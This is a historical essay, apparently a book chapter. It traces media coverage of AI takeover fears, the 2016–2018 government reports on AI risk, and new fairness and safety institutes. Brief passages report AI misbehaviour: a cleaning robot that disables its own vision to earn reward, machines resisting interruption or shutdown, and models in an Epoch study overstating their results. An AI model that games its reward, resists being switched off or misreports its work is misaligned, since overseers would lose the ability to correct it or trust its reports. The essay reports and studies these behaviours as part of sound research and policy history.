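Krakovna complained that most articles on advanced AI were "alarmist Terminator-ridden pieces", which had led AI researchers to dismiss a caricature. Bostrom had the same complaint. As Simeone notes, he laments in *Superintelligence* that "those inane Terminator pictures are taking a toll". The World Economic Forum article denied that the worry was about a machine that would suddenly "wake up" and want to wipe people out, and Dafoe and Russell likewise denied that they feared a "spontaneous malevolent consciousness".

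So when Ng said he saw no path by which software would "turn evil", he was denying a claim these researchers had not made. Floridi read them more closely, but in the Financial Times he too attributed to Musk a fear of a "Terminator-like" machine, although Musk's own comparison at MIT had been with HAL.

However, the safety researchers could not completely distance themselves from science fiction. I. J. Good's account of the intelligence explosion, which Floridi quotes in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, includes the remark that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". Good later worked as a consultant on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

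## How much of the press coverage was about killer robots

The writers who told people to forget the Terminator assumed that the press was full of killer robot stories, but they rarely counted them. Engineers made the same complaint. In the Guardian, Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called coverage of AI "sensationalised crap". Rasmus Nielsen, then director of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that many computer scientists grumble in private about relentlessly negative stories obsessed with killer robots.

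Much of the research on press coverage of AI measures only how gloomy it was, which doesn't establish how much of it was about machine takeover. Coverage might have been mostly gloomy without being mostly about takeover. Takeover might also have had more space than bias even if most coverage was cheerful.

### Tone

Garvey and Maskal gave the name "Terminator Syndrome" to the belief that hostile coverage, with its pictures from the film, is to blame for public worry about AI. They feared that scientists and developers who believed this would give up on talking to journalists and the public. To test the belief, they ran news from 1956 to 2018 through a Google program that scores how positive or negative a text's language is. They found no support for the claim that coverage was negative. Health reporting, the field they were writing for, was especially positive. *Population health AI researchers'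 perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* examined 90 newspaper articles, most of them British, and rated 78 as positive and four as negative.

A sentiment score doesn't measure how much of the coverage was about killer robots, though. A program that reads only text will rate a hopeful article about cancer scans as positive even if the picture above it shows a metal skull, and it will rate an article about racist parole software as negative even if no robot appears in it.

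For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, a co-chair of the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, collected more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots in the New York Times between January 1986 and May 2016. They paid three online workers per paragraph to judge how optimistic it was and whether it expressed particular hopes or fears. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years.

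One of the fears on the list was "loss of control", which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with Skynet and the film *Ex Machina*. The share of the newspaper's AI articles that mentioned it more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s, so the essayists were right that they were hearing more of it. But it came up only 231 times in thirty years, in under 3 per cent of the paragraphs, even though Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers ticked it. One of their examples, a 2009 paragraph about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of control, evidently describes the AAAI panel. The count therefore includes coverage of a meeting that doubted the danger.

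The workers had no category for discrimination or privacy. Fast and Horvitz based their categories partly on the AAAI panel's report, which did not mention discrimination either. Their figures show that takeover was a small part of the newspaper's coverage, but not whether it received more coverage than bias.

### Counting the robots

The best source for comparing topics is *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019). It sampled 399 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. More than half of the articles came from the New York Times. Trained students recorded the main topic of each article. Business was the most common, with 143 articles, followed by science and technology with 96 and politics with 49. Threats were the main topic of 34 articles, ethics of 25 and science fiction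 of 15.

About one article in eight was mainly about threats or science fiction, twice as many as were mainly about ethics. That gives the essayists some support, although a threat need not involve a takeover. But among all the risks that articles mentioned, including those that were not the main topic, the most common were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and lost privacy. Journalists wrote about all three in more specific terms than they used for threats to human existence.

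The share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8.1 per cent in 2017 to 26.8 per cent in 2018, and the share that touched on threats reached its highest level in the same year. This is evidence against the idea that one subject pushes the other out of the newspapers. Most of the ethics coverage was thin. Articles tended to raise a general question about privacy or misuse in the opening or closing paragraph and not discuss it further. *AI in the Headlines*, a separate study of how the media treated AI ethics, also found the coverage shallow, though fairly realistic and practical.

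*From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a small study of three major newspapers and a cable news network, suggests otherwise. The University of Delaware thesis found that the two most common ways of presenting AI were as social progress and as runaway science, in the manner of Frankenstein's monster or Pandora's box. Most of the stories were still positive.

The largest count comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched American news sources from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI. They then looked for phrases typical of four ways of talking about it:

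| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Of these, in the New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between countries or companies | 1,702 | 105 |
| A world without work | 688 | 79 |
| An economic gold rush | 670 | 7 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 121 |

Killer robots appeared in about one in 260 articles about AI. Their share of articles peaked in 2015, when they were almost as common a topic as competition, and fell to 0.2 per cent by 2020.

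These numbers are an imperfect measure of press coverage, because over two-fifths of the collection came from three services that distribute companies' press releases, and companies have no reason to mention killer robots in those. The New York Times supplied about 3 per cent. In its AI articles, killer robots were the most common of the four frames and appeared in roughly one in thirty, which is close to the rate that Fast and Horvitz's figures suggest for loss of control.

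The search also missed some articles that belonged under one of the frames. Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 articles and found six of these, or 2.4 per cent. The search had found a frame in only 2.6 per cent of all AI articles, so it may have missed nearly as many as it caught.

Imbrie and colleagues also used "killer robots" in the campaigners' sense, and most of their search terms came from arms control, such as "laws of war" and "autonomous weapons". They also included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", but left out "terminator" because it brought up too many irrelevant articles. They link the 2015 peak to publicity by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a treaty. Many of the killer robots in that year's news were probably weapons that diplomats were discussing. Even so, these articles mentioned Elon Musk more often than any other person.

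### What people had heard and what they feared

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and Cave's centre at Cambridge published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which says that the Terminator is "the image of choice" for many British news outlets when they discuss AI safety. The claim is based on four workshops with more than 150 experts rather than a count of images. It is consistent with the counts of articles, since AI safety can be a small part of the news and still nearly always appear under the same photograph. According to the report, editors choose an image everyone knows because they need clicks and have little time.

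The report warns that too much attention to implausible AI "could overshadow" concerns about bias, privacy and the accuracy of automated decisions, but it does not show that this had happened. Some participants thought extreme fear could be useful, because it had helped to build a concern for safety into the nuclear industry. The report also suggests that researchers can use well-known stories to get an audience's attention, by pointing out how implausible the stories are and then explaining what AI really does.

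To find out what the public believed, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. Those who had heard of AI, 85 per cent of the total, saw eight statements about what it might do. These are the answers for five of them:

| AI might... | Had heard this | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace the need for people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
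| make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |

The takeover statement was well known and worried many people, but more people worried about being replaced or about losing human company. Cave and colleagues did not ask about biased decisions or surveillance, so nobody can tell from the answers whether people feared takeover more than these harms, which the essayists wanted them to think about.

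Forty-four per cent had heard of an idea that took up perhaps 3 per cent of the AI coverage in a leading American newspaper. The comparison is rough, since the countries differ and people also hear things in conversation. But readers don't remember news in proportion to its volume. They may remember a physicist's warning about the end of the human race long after they have forgotten a dozen product launches, and films remind them of the idea. Participants in an experiment for the Delaware thesis drew on threatening computers and killer robots from entertainment when they explained AI in their own words.

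Cave and colleagues found less evidence of this. They asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, and a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*.

Other polls from the period show both kinds of worry. In a 2015 British Science Association poll, which Fast and Horvitz cite, one person in three considered the rise of AI a threat to humanity. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, which Chuan and colleagues cite, 76 per cent of Americans feared that robotics and AI would increase inequality.

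People who mention a science fiction film may also be raising a real concern. *See Spot save lives*, a study of tweets about Boston Dynamics's four-legged robots, counted 400 mentions of *Terminator* and 1,041 of the television series *Black Mirror*. Some Twitter users brought up Skynet to express suspicion of the company's ties to the military and to Google, which owned it at the time. An expert who noticed only the film reference would have missed a reasonable question about who was paying for the robots.

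### Coverage since ChatGPT

Press coverage of AI became more negative after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a University of Málaga study, compared headlines in ten European and American newspapers from the six months before the release and the six months after. The number of headlines about AI rose from 273 to 1,409. Negative sentiment increased by 59 per cent and positive sentiment fell by 26 per cent.

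The Málaga researchers also built an index of "AI anxiety" from features of headline wording, such as whether AI is the one acting and whether the headline hints at an uncertain future. The index measures how far headlines present AI as alien and independent of people, which is broader than fear of takeover. It rose by 61 per cent in regional newspapers but fell by 7 per cent in national ones.

Coverage on technology websites remained more positive. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles published up to July 2024 by outlets such as Wired and TechCrunch. Their tone was positive overall, though both positive and negative language became more common after 2022. *The guarded engagement loop* summarises a large study of headlines worldwide, which found that most were neutral and that more of the rest were negative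 than positive.

Frightening stories about AI may have changed more in form than in their share of the news. João Magalhães and Rik Smit read coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, which are real dangers rather than film plots. The researchers' main finding was that journalists treated AI as inevitable but left open where it would lead. Magalhães thought this served the large technology companies because it left little room for people who wanted to resist the technology altogether. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) found that journalists in British news about generative AI presented the systems as human-like, revolutionary and important.

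*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) concludes from earlier research that existential risk is not a prominent concern for most people either, and that they worry more about concrete matters such as losing their jobs.

### What filled the newspapers instead

Robots took up little of the coverage, and in Britain it was probably industry news that left little space for stories about bias. The Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) summarises a Reuters Institute study, led by J. Scott Brennen, of 760 articles published over eight months by six news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, from smartphones to sex robots. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and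 six times as many as from government. Journalists rarely asked whether an AI product was the best solution to the problem it was supposed to solve.

Musk appeared in 12 per cent of these articles, though his companies were also in the news for other reasons. Discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy did get coverage, mainly in left-leaning outlets, while right-leaning ones focused more on economics and geopolitics. American newspapers also relied on business sources, with almost 65 per cent of the articles in Chuan and colleagues' sample citing someone from a company. Nielsen notes that a review of 30 studies from various countries found mostly positive judgements of AI and an emphasis on economics.

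The premise of the contrast was therefore wrong about the press as a whole, and more wrong in 2018 than in 2015. It was closer to the truth about articles that discussed AI's dangers, and about the newspapers that the essayists read and wrote for. Crawford published her complaint in the New York Times, which ran more articles with the killer robots frame than any other outlet that Imbrie and colleagues list. But a reader who wanted more reporting on biased software in those years had better reason to complain about coverage of product launches than about coverage of killer robots. Socher and Giannandrea worked for companies that were launching the products, so they had little reason to point this out.

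## Government reports of 2016 to 2018 and their view of long-term risk

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public directly for its views on AI. Anyone could send comments of up to 2,000 words, and OSTP received 161 responses. Felten and Lyons (2016) reported in *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that these came from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. Besides the four workshops that Crawford and Calo helped to organise, OSTP held a session at an entrepreneurship summit in Palo Alto. More than 2,000 people attended these events in person.

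Officials drew on all this for *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The White House published it on 12 October 2016. Of the official reports from these years, it gives the clearest reasons for setting superintelligence aside.

### "Little impact on current policy"

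The council thought a "broad chasm" separated the AI of 2016, which did single tasks, from general AI. Researchers had tried for decades to build general AI by extending narrow systems and had made little progress. The council therefore agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In the cover letter, President Obama's science adviser and his chief technology officer called human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years.

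The council described the intelligence explosion and added in a footnote that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after it passed the human level. In the worst version, people would lose control of their future or even die out. The council remarked that this idea "has long been the subject of science fiction stories", and that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. It contrasted this with a "more positive view", which it attributed to many researchers, of machines that work as helpers and teammates and are designed to operate safely. The two views are compatible, since safety researchers also want machines like that but worry that nobody yet knows how to design them.

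The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Its reasoning can be set out in three steps:

1. The fears about superintelligence are either justified or not.
2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in either case.
3. The government therefore does not need to settle whether the fears are justified, and they should not be the main driver of its policy.

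The council argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the milder ones already visible, such as failures of security, privacy and safety, while the government invested in research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed".

The council's argument is valid, because a government that would act the same way whether or not superintelligence is coming does not need to estimate its probability. The essayists who called worry about takeover a distraction had to assume that takeover was unlikely, but the council's conclusion does not depend on that assumption or on its sentence about science fiction. The contrast with fiction made the fears sound less serious, but the council's argument for setting them aside was about policy.

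### When the policies are the same

The argument depends on its second step, and the council had some good evidence for it. At the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control, several speakers referred to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper by Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google, and five others. The council quoted at length the paper's running example, a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. If rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. Behavior that is sensible on a factory floor might be dangerous in an office. Anyone who wants to sell cleaning robots or control a superintelligence has to solve these problems.

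The council thought that work on fairness overlapped in the same way, because engineers there are also trying to prevent behaviour that nobody intended. It borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a company trains a program to detect false names and the program learns that a first name appearing only once in the data is probably invented. The program will then flag people from a small ethnic group with its own names more often, even though no one has singled them out and the data represent the population accurately. Better ways to test and explain such a program would be useful whatever one believes about superintelligence.

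The policies can also be the same if there will be time to change them later. The council recommended that a federal subcommittee watch for milestones toward general AI and report them to senior officials, that the government monitor progress abroad, and that companies warn the government when they expected to reach a milestone soon. Obama took the same view in an interview with *Wired*, quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. He saw some prudence in looking for signs of general AI. If it was three or five decades away, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to see it coming and work out what to do.

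This approach assumes that a warning will leave enough time to prepare. A government can order an audit of parole software within months, but negotiating a treaty or developing a science of controlling machines more capable than their makers might take decades. The approach also assumes that a warning will come. The council could follow progress because universities and companies published most of their basic research, but it acknowledged that competition might make companies more secretive.

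In 2016, the right policy on AI research already depended partly on whether fears about general AI were justified. If they were unfounded, faster progress towards general AI was simply welcome, but if they were justified, a government should want research on control to get well ahead first. The National Science and Technology Council wanted a steady increase in spending on AI research, with an emphasis on basic and long-term work. Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, had told the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. The cover letter of a companion volume, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), opens by noting that intelligent computers have long been a subject of science fiction but now affect daily life. Yet the plan also includes general AI among the aims of federal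 research.

The council also recommended research on long-term challenges whether or not the fears are justified, which made the two cases look more alike than they are. Such research is a kind of insurance, worth funding only if there is some chance that the fears are justified. The council did not say how much to spend. The right amount depends on how large that chance is, and the council's argument was supposed to make estimating it unnecessary.

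### What the worried asked for

Still, in 2016 the people who took the fears most seriously were asking for little that the council opposed. In the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which collects the public comments, they mostly requested research. Bostrom's institute proposed four topics that it thought ready to start:

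- keeping a system's behaviour on course when people can check it only rarely;
- making sure that a system does not resist interruption;
- preventing it from satisfying the letter of its instructions in destructive ways;
- inferring what people want from how they behave.

Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, suggested public funding for research on systems that learn their users' values. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, advised against broad regulation.

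When the council's report came out, MIRI called it "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable. This response suggests that the council's remark about science fiction did not shut safety researchers out. They had wanted officials to discuss their subject and endorse research on it, and the council did both, although its endorsement did not guarantee funding. The strategic plan also described building human values into AI systems as "an open research area". The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI, 2022) later quoted that line to OSTP and agreed that the area was important.

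The people AI was already harming did not get binding rules to protect them either. The council discussed ProPublica's findings about risk scores and recommended that federal agencies take "extra care" over the fairness of systems that make important decisions about individuals, and that they review the terms of grants that pay for such systems in states and cities. These recommendations were more specific than anything it proposed on superintelligence, but they covered only government bodies and the systems that federal money helped to buy.

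### Who brought up the Terminator

A few members of the public wrote to OSTP about *The Terminator* in earnest. One asked, "Haven't any of you seen Terminator?" and argued that a self-aware machine would not want to be switched off. Another wrote only "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Organisations mentioned films and science fiction to dismiss them, and their aims varied with the type of organisation.

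The two main scientific societies wanted research funding and wanted the government to listen to researchers. AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom had described it, and that nobody should curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat and potential dystopian futures". The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, ACM SIGAI, complained that the media featured science fiction scenarios and the opinions of "celebrity non-experts". It feared a familiar cycle in which people expect too much of AI, use it carelessly, are disappointed and turn against the research. It asked officials to consult AI researchers and their professional organisations, naming itself and AAAI, in any decision. This is a clear case of boundary work, since the societies told the government to ignore non-experts and consult AI researchers instead.

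Both societies took safety seriously. AAAI called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and funding for it, and wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. It wanted the discipline to study loss of control, but insisted that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. AAAI therefore supported much of the research Bostrom wanted, even though it dismissed his conclusion.

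Business groups and free-market think tanks wanted the government to hold back on new AI regulation. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could acquire "a will and consciousness of its own", and warned that misconceptions made reckless regulation more likely. It thought existing laws were sufficient to cover privacy, security, safety and ethics. In the same set of comments, Soares gave the safety researchers' usual answer, that they worried about machines pursuing their programmed goals "all too well".

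The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, drew the fullest contrast between science fiction and realistic harm. It wrote that fanciful doomsday scenarios "belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs", and quoted Atkinson, who had arranged the Luddite award. It recommended that officials avoid speaking about hypothetical catastrophes and that regulators not act until harm became realistic enough to justify it.

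The Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of Atkinson's foundation, asked OSTP to dispel the myth that AI would eradicate the human race. In the same submission, it opposed any law requiring companies to open their algorithms to public inspection for bias. The group wanted less government action on both AI takeover and discrimination, so dismissing the first risk did not lead it to support action on the second.

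The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 American organisations, asked for action on present discrimination without mentioning robots, films or superintelligence. It described how programs trained on historical data can repeat past bias in hiring and policing, said that independent review might be necessary, and asked for more research on detecting discrimination.

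Some people who were neither celebrities nor members of safety institutes also worried about long-term risk. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that nobody should impede narrow AI, but that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price reminded the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that I. J. Good had thought his own remarks on ultraintelligent machines "worthy of emphasis outside science fiction".

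The council reported that commenters generally agreed that broad regulation of AI would be inadvisable, and it proposed to start from existing rules and adapt them where necessary. Business groups had wanted this outcome, but MIRI had given the same advice for different reasons, so the contrast with fiction can't explain much of it. Niskanen had asked the council not to discuss catastrophe, but the council did discuss human extinction, if only to set it aside.

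### Stanford, Westminster and Strasbourg

A month before the White House published its report, a Stanford panel was more reassuring. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel's seventeen members included Calo and Etzioni. The standing committee of AI100, Stanford's planned hundred-year study of AI, had asked the panel about a typical North American city in 2030, and the panel chose to focus on eight areas, including transport, health care and policing. The finding was reasonable within those limits, but it did not apply to the years after 2030. The panel also wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible", but a study of city life over 14 years cannot support a claim about what is possible.

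The panel was more willing to look ahead on economics. Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* quotes the panel's view that it was "not too soon" to debate how people should share the gains of an economy dominated by AI. Such an economy was also speculative, so the panel evidently thought some speculative problems were worth debating early.

In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) came out on the same day as the White House report. The committee had heard from both sides. Its *Oral evidence* (2016) lists written submissions from AAAI and, jointly, from four organisations concerned with existential risk, including Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute. Introducing the report, the acting chair, Tania Mathias, said that AI had some way to go before it resembled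 the robots of *Star Wars*, but that "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact". She thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole sector, but vital to begin examining the ethical and legal consequences immediately. Business Insider covered the report under the headline *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*.

Mathias used the gap between films and reality as a reason to start early, whereas Niskanen had used it as a reason to wait. *Back to the future* (2016), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, reported that the committee proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles for governing the technology. Such a body could have monitored both present harms and progress towards general AI, so nobody would have had to decide in 2016 which mattered more.

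The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, treats fiction as part of the subject's history. It begins with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek, whose play introduced the word "robot". It also applies Asimov's laws to the designers, producers and operators of robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. Most of the resolution concerns practical matters such as liability, insurance, care robots and jobs.

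The Parliament softened its language about the long term. In the draft of May 2016, the rapporteur, Mady Delvaux, wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that this could threaten humanity's control over its own destiny and even its survival. The final text retains the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, but omits the estimate of a few decades and the warning about human control and survival.

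The European Parliament drew more criticism for asking the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots a legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter that the idea rested on an overestimate of what robots could do and a view of them distorted by science fiction. The complaint about fiction was justified in this case. If a robot is liable for an accident, its manufacturer may not be, and the victim's compensation would then depend on whether somebody had given the robot money or insurance. The Commission, which was then setting up its own expert group on AI, did not adopt the idea.

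That same month the House of Lords committee on AI published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018). The committee wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but believed the real opportunities and risks to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It then discussed data monopolies, prejudice in automated decisions and systems whose decisions cannot be explained. It advised the government to explain the risks of AI rather than promote an entirely positive view, whereas Niskanen had wanted officials to manage the public mood. It also considered blanket regulation inappropriate at that stage. One of its five proposed principles was that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people, which would apply equally to a biased weapon and a treacherous superintelligence.

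### The forecast after ten years

The White House's 20-year forecast runs until October 2036, so it could still come true, but the council's own report contains several reasons to doubt it. The report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought human-level general AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036. A footnote cites a review that found technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. The council took its lesson from the field's history of excessive optimism. Herbert Simon, for example, predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

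The researchers the council consulted suggested three kinds of milestone, which are a fairer test than the date. One was a single method that does the work of several. Another was transfer learning, in which a program trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Large language models reached both of these milestones years ago. The remaining kind was success at broad, loosely structured tasks, such as a robot doing all routine housework as well as a person. Language models can now do a much broader range of tasks, but their success with text doesn't show that a robot can do housework.

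By late 2026 AI had gone well beyond these examples in intellectual work. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, October 2026) reported that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. In the same month an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some logic problems are for computers, with a proof that a computer had checked (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced *ARC-AGI-3*, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard version (results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

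The models are not yet general AI in the council's sense, because they still fall short of people at some cognitive tasks. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. The better model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and both overstated their results. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. That gap is still much narrower than the chasm of 2016, when AI lacked nearly all of general intelligence. Planning in 2016 on having at least two decades would have been a mistake, even if closing the remaining gap takes another ten years.

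The claim that policy would be the same whether or not fears about superintelligence are justified has held up less well than the date. Amodei, whose example of a cleaning robot the council had used to illustrate AI safety, now runs the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) called for laws that would let the government block risky training and would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A government would have little reason to impose that delay if it considered the fears groundless, and might well find it too short if it considered them justified.

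## New institutes, conferences and lists of principles, 2016 to 2019

One of the four AI workshops the White House held in 2016 became a research institute. Crawford chaired the New York workshop that July with Meredith Whittaker of Google, and they called it AI Now. The subtitle of their report limits its scope to "The Social and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Near-Term". In *Why Equality and Social Impact Must Be Part of the A.I. Future*, a profile of Crawford for the South by Southwest festival's magazine, Shepard (2016) told readers to emphasize "Now".

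Crawford said in the profile that the harms already affecting marginalised people were "a much bigger concern to me than killer robots of the future". But she wanted people who make films and television in her audience, and hoped that Sam Esmail, the creator of *Mr. Robot*, would write about a society in which AI is as ordinary as water pipes and traffic lights.

Crawford and Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017. When the institute announced its report that October, Whittaker complained of "a tendency to focus on the distant future" while important institutions were already adopting systems with no agreed way to test them (AI Now Institute, 2017). Crawford and Calo had argued much the same in *Nature*, but the institute also made demands.

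*AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) made ten recommendations. The boldest was that public bodies responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education should immediately stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine, and use only systems open to validation, auditing or public review. A year earlier, the White House had asked federal agencies only for "extra care". The institute's next report, *AI Now Report 2018* (2018), began by calling on governments to regulate AI by giving more power to the agencies that already oversee particular sectors.

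The institute took its name from the contrast with fiction, which also helped explain its purpose to newcomers, but it supported its recommendations with evidence from ProPublica's investigation and the pneumonia system that had misjudged asthma patients.

The public symposium in 2017 had 299 attendees and another 390 people on the waiting list, according to Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), who evaluated one of the institute's funders. Google hosted parties at its offices for people who wanted to watch the livestream.

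### FAT* and AIES

In February 2018 two new conferences met for the first time, one in New York and one in New Orleans. The New York conference was FAT* (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), now called FAccT. It grew out of small annual workshops on fairness, held alongside the main machine-learning conferences since 2014, and a grant of $166,714 allowed the organisers to turn them into a separate event. One organiser later told Etulain and colleagues that the conference had helped to make the subject legitimate in technical fields that had not taken it seriously. Fairness researchers had also needed to persuade their colleagues that their work was real science.

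Two papers from the first year illustrate its range. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Chelsea Barabas and colleagues questioned any use of risk scores in criminal justice, arguing that courts should use data to learn what leads people to offend and what might help them, rather than to predict who will reoffend.

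AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery founded AIES, the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, and held the first one beside AAAI's annual meeting. In 2016 both societies had warned the White House against science fiction scenarios, but their conference was open to work on advanced AI from the beginning. In the first year Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both of Cambridge, presented a paper on the dangers of describing AI development as a race between nations. Ryan Carey examined a proposal to make machines unsure what people want, so that they would let people switch them off, and showed that this safeguard can fail if the designers make mistakes. The conference also took papers on fairness. Zachary Lipton, who had complained about sensationalised coverage, later contributed one with two colleagues on what happens when only some employers adopt fair hiring software.

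AIES also included people who thought speculation did harm. At the 2020 conference, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued against debating robot rights while AI was harming people. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020) opens with a summary of their paper, which says that discussing an imaginary future "takes away focus and perhaps resources" from people harmed by biased systems today.

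A safety researcher had little reason to send a paper to FAT*, whose name covered fairness, accountability and transparency but not the control of advanced AI. Specialised conferences always leave subjects out, and this need not reflect hostility. But the division meant that a young researcher who went only to FAT* could spend years in the field without having to answer a safety researcher's argument, and someone who worked only on advanced AI could just as easily avoid Barabas's.

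### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Its charter covered fairness, transparency, privacy and the reliability of AI systems, and companies and outside organisations were supposed to have equal representation. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute joined in 2017, along with Human Rights Watch and Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies technology's social effects. The Partnership therefore brought together people from both communities at a time when they seldom went to the same conferences.

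The more serious disagreement within the Partnership was between the companies and the other members. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020. In a letter quoted by Etulain and colleagues, it said it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Crawford and Calo had predicted something like this in 2016, when they counted the Partnership among the measures that leave companies free to test their products on the public.

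### Who paid

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute announced that Elon Musk had donated $10 million to its research program (Galef, 2015). Most of the money was to go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy (CSER, 2015). Nearly 300 teams applied for the first roughly $6 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because its staff thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, helped review the applications.

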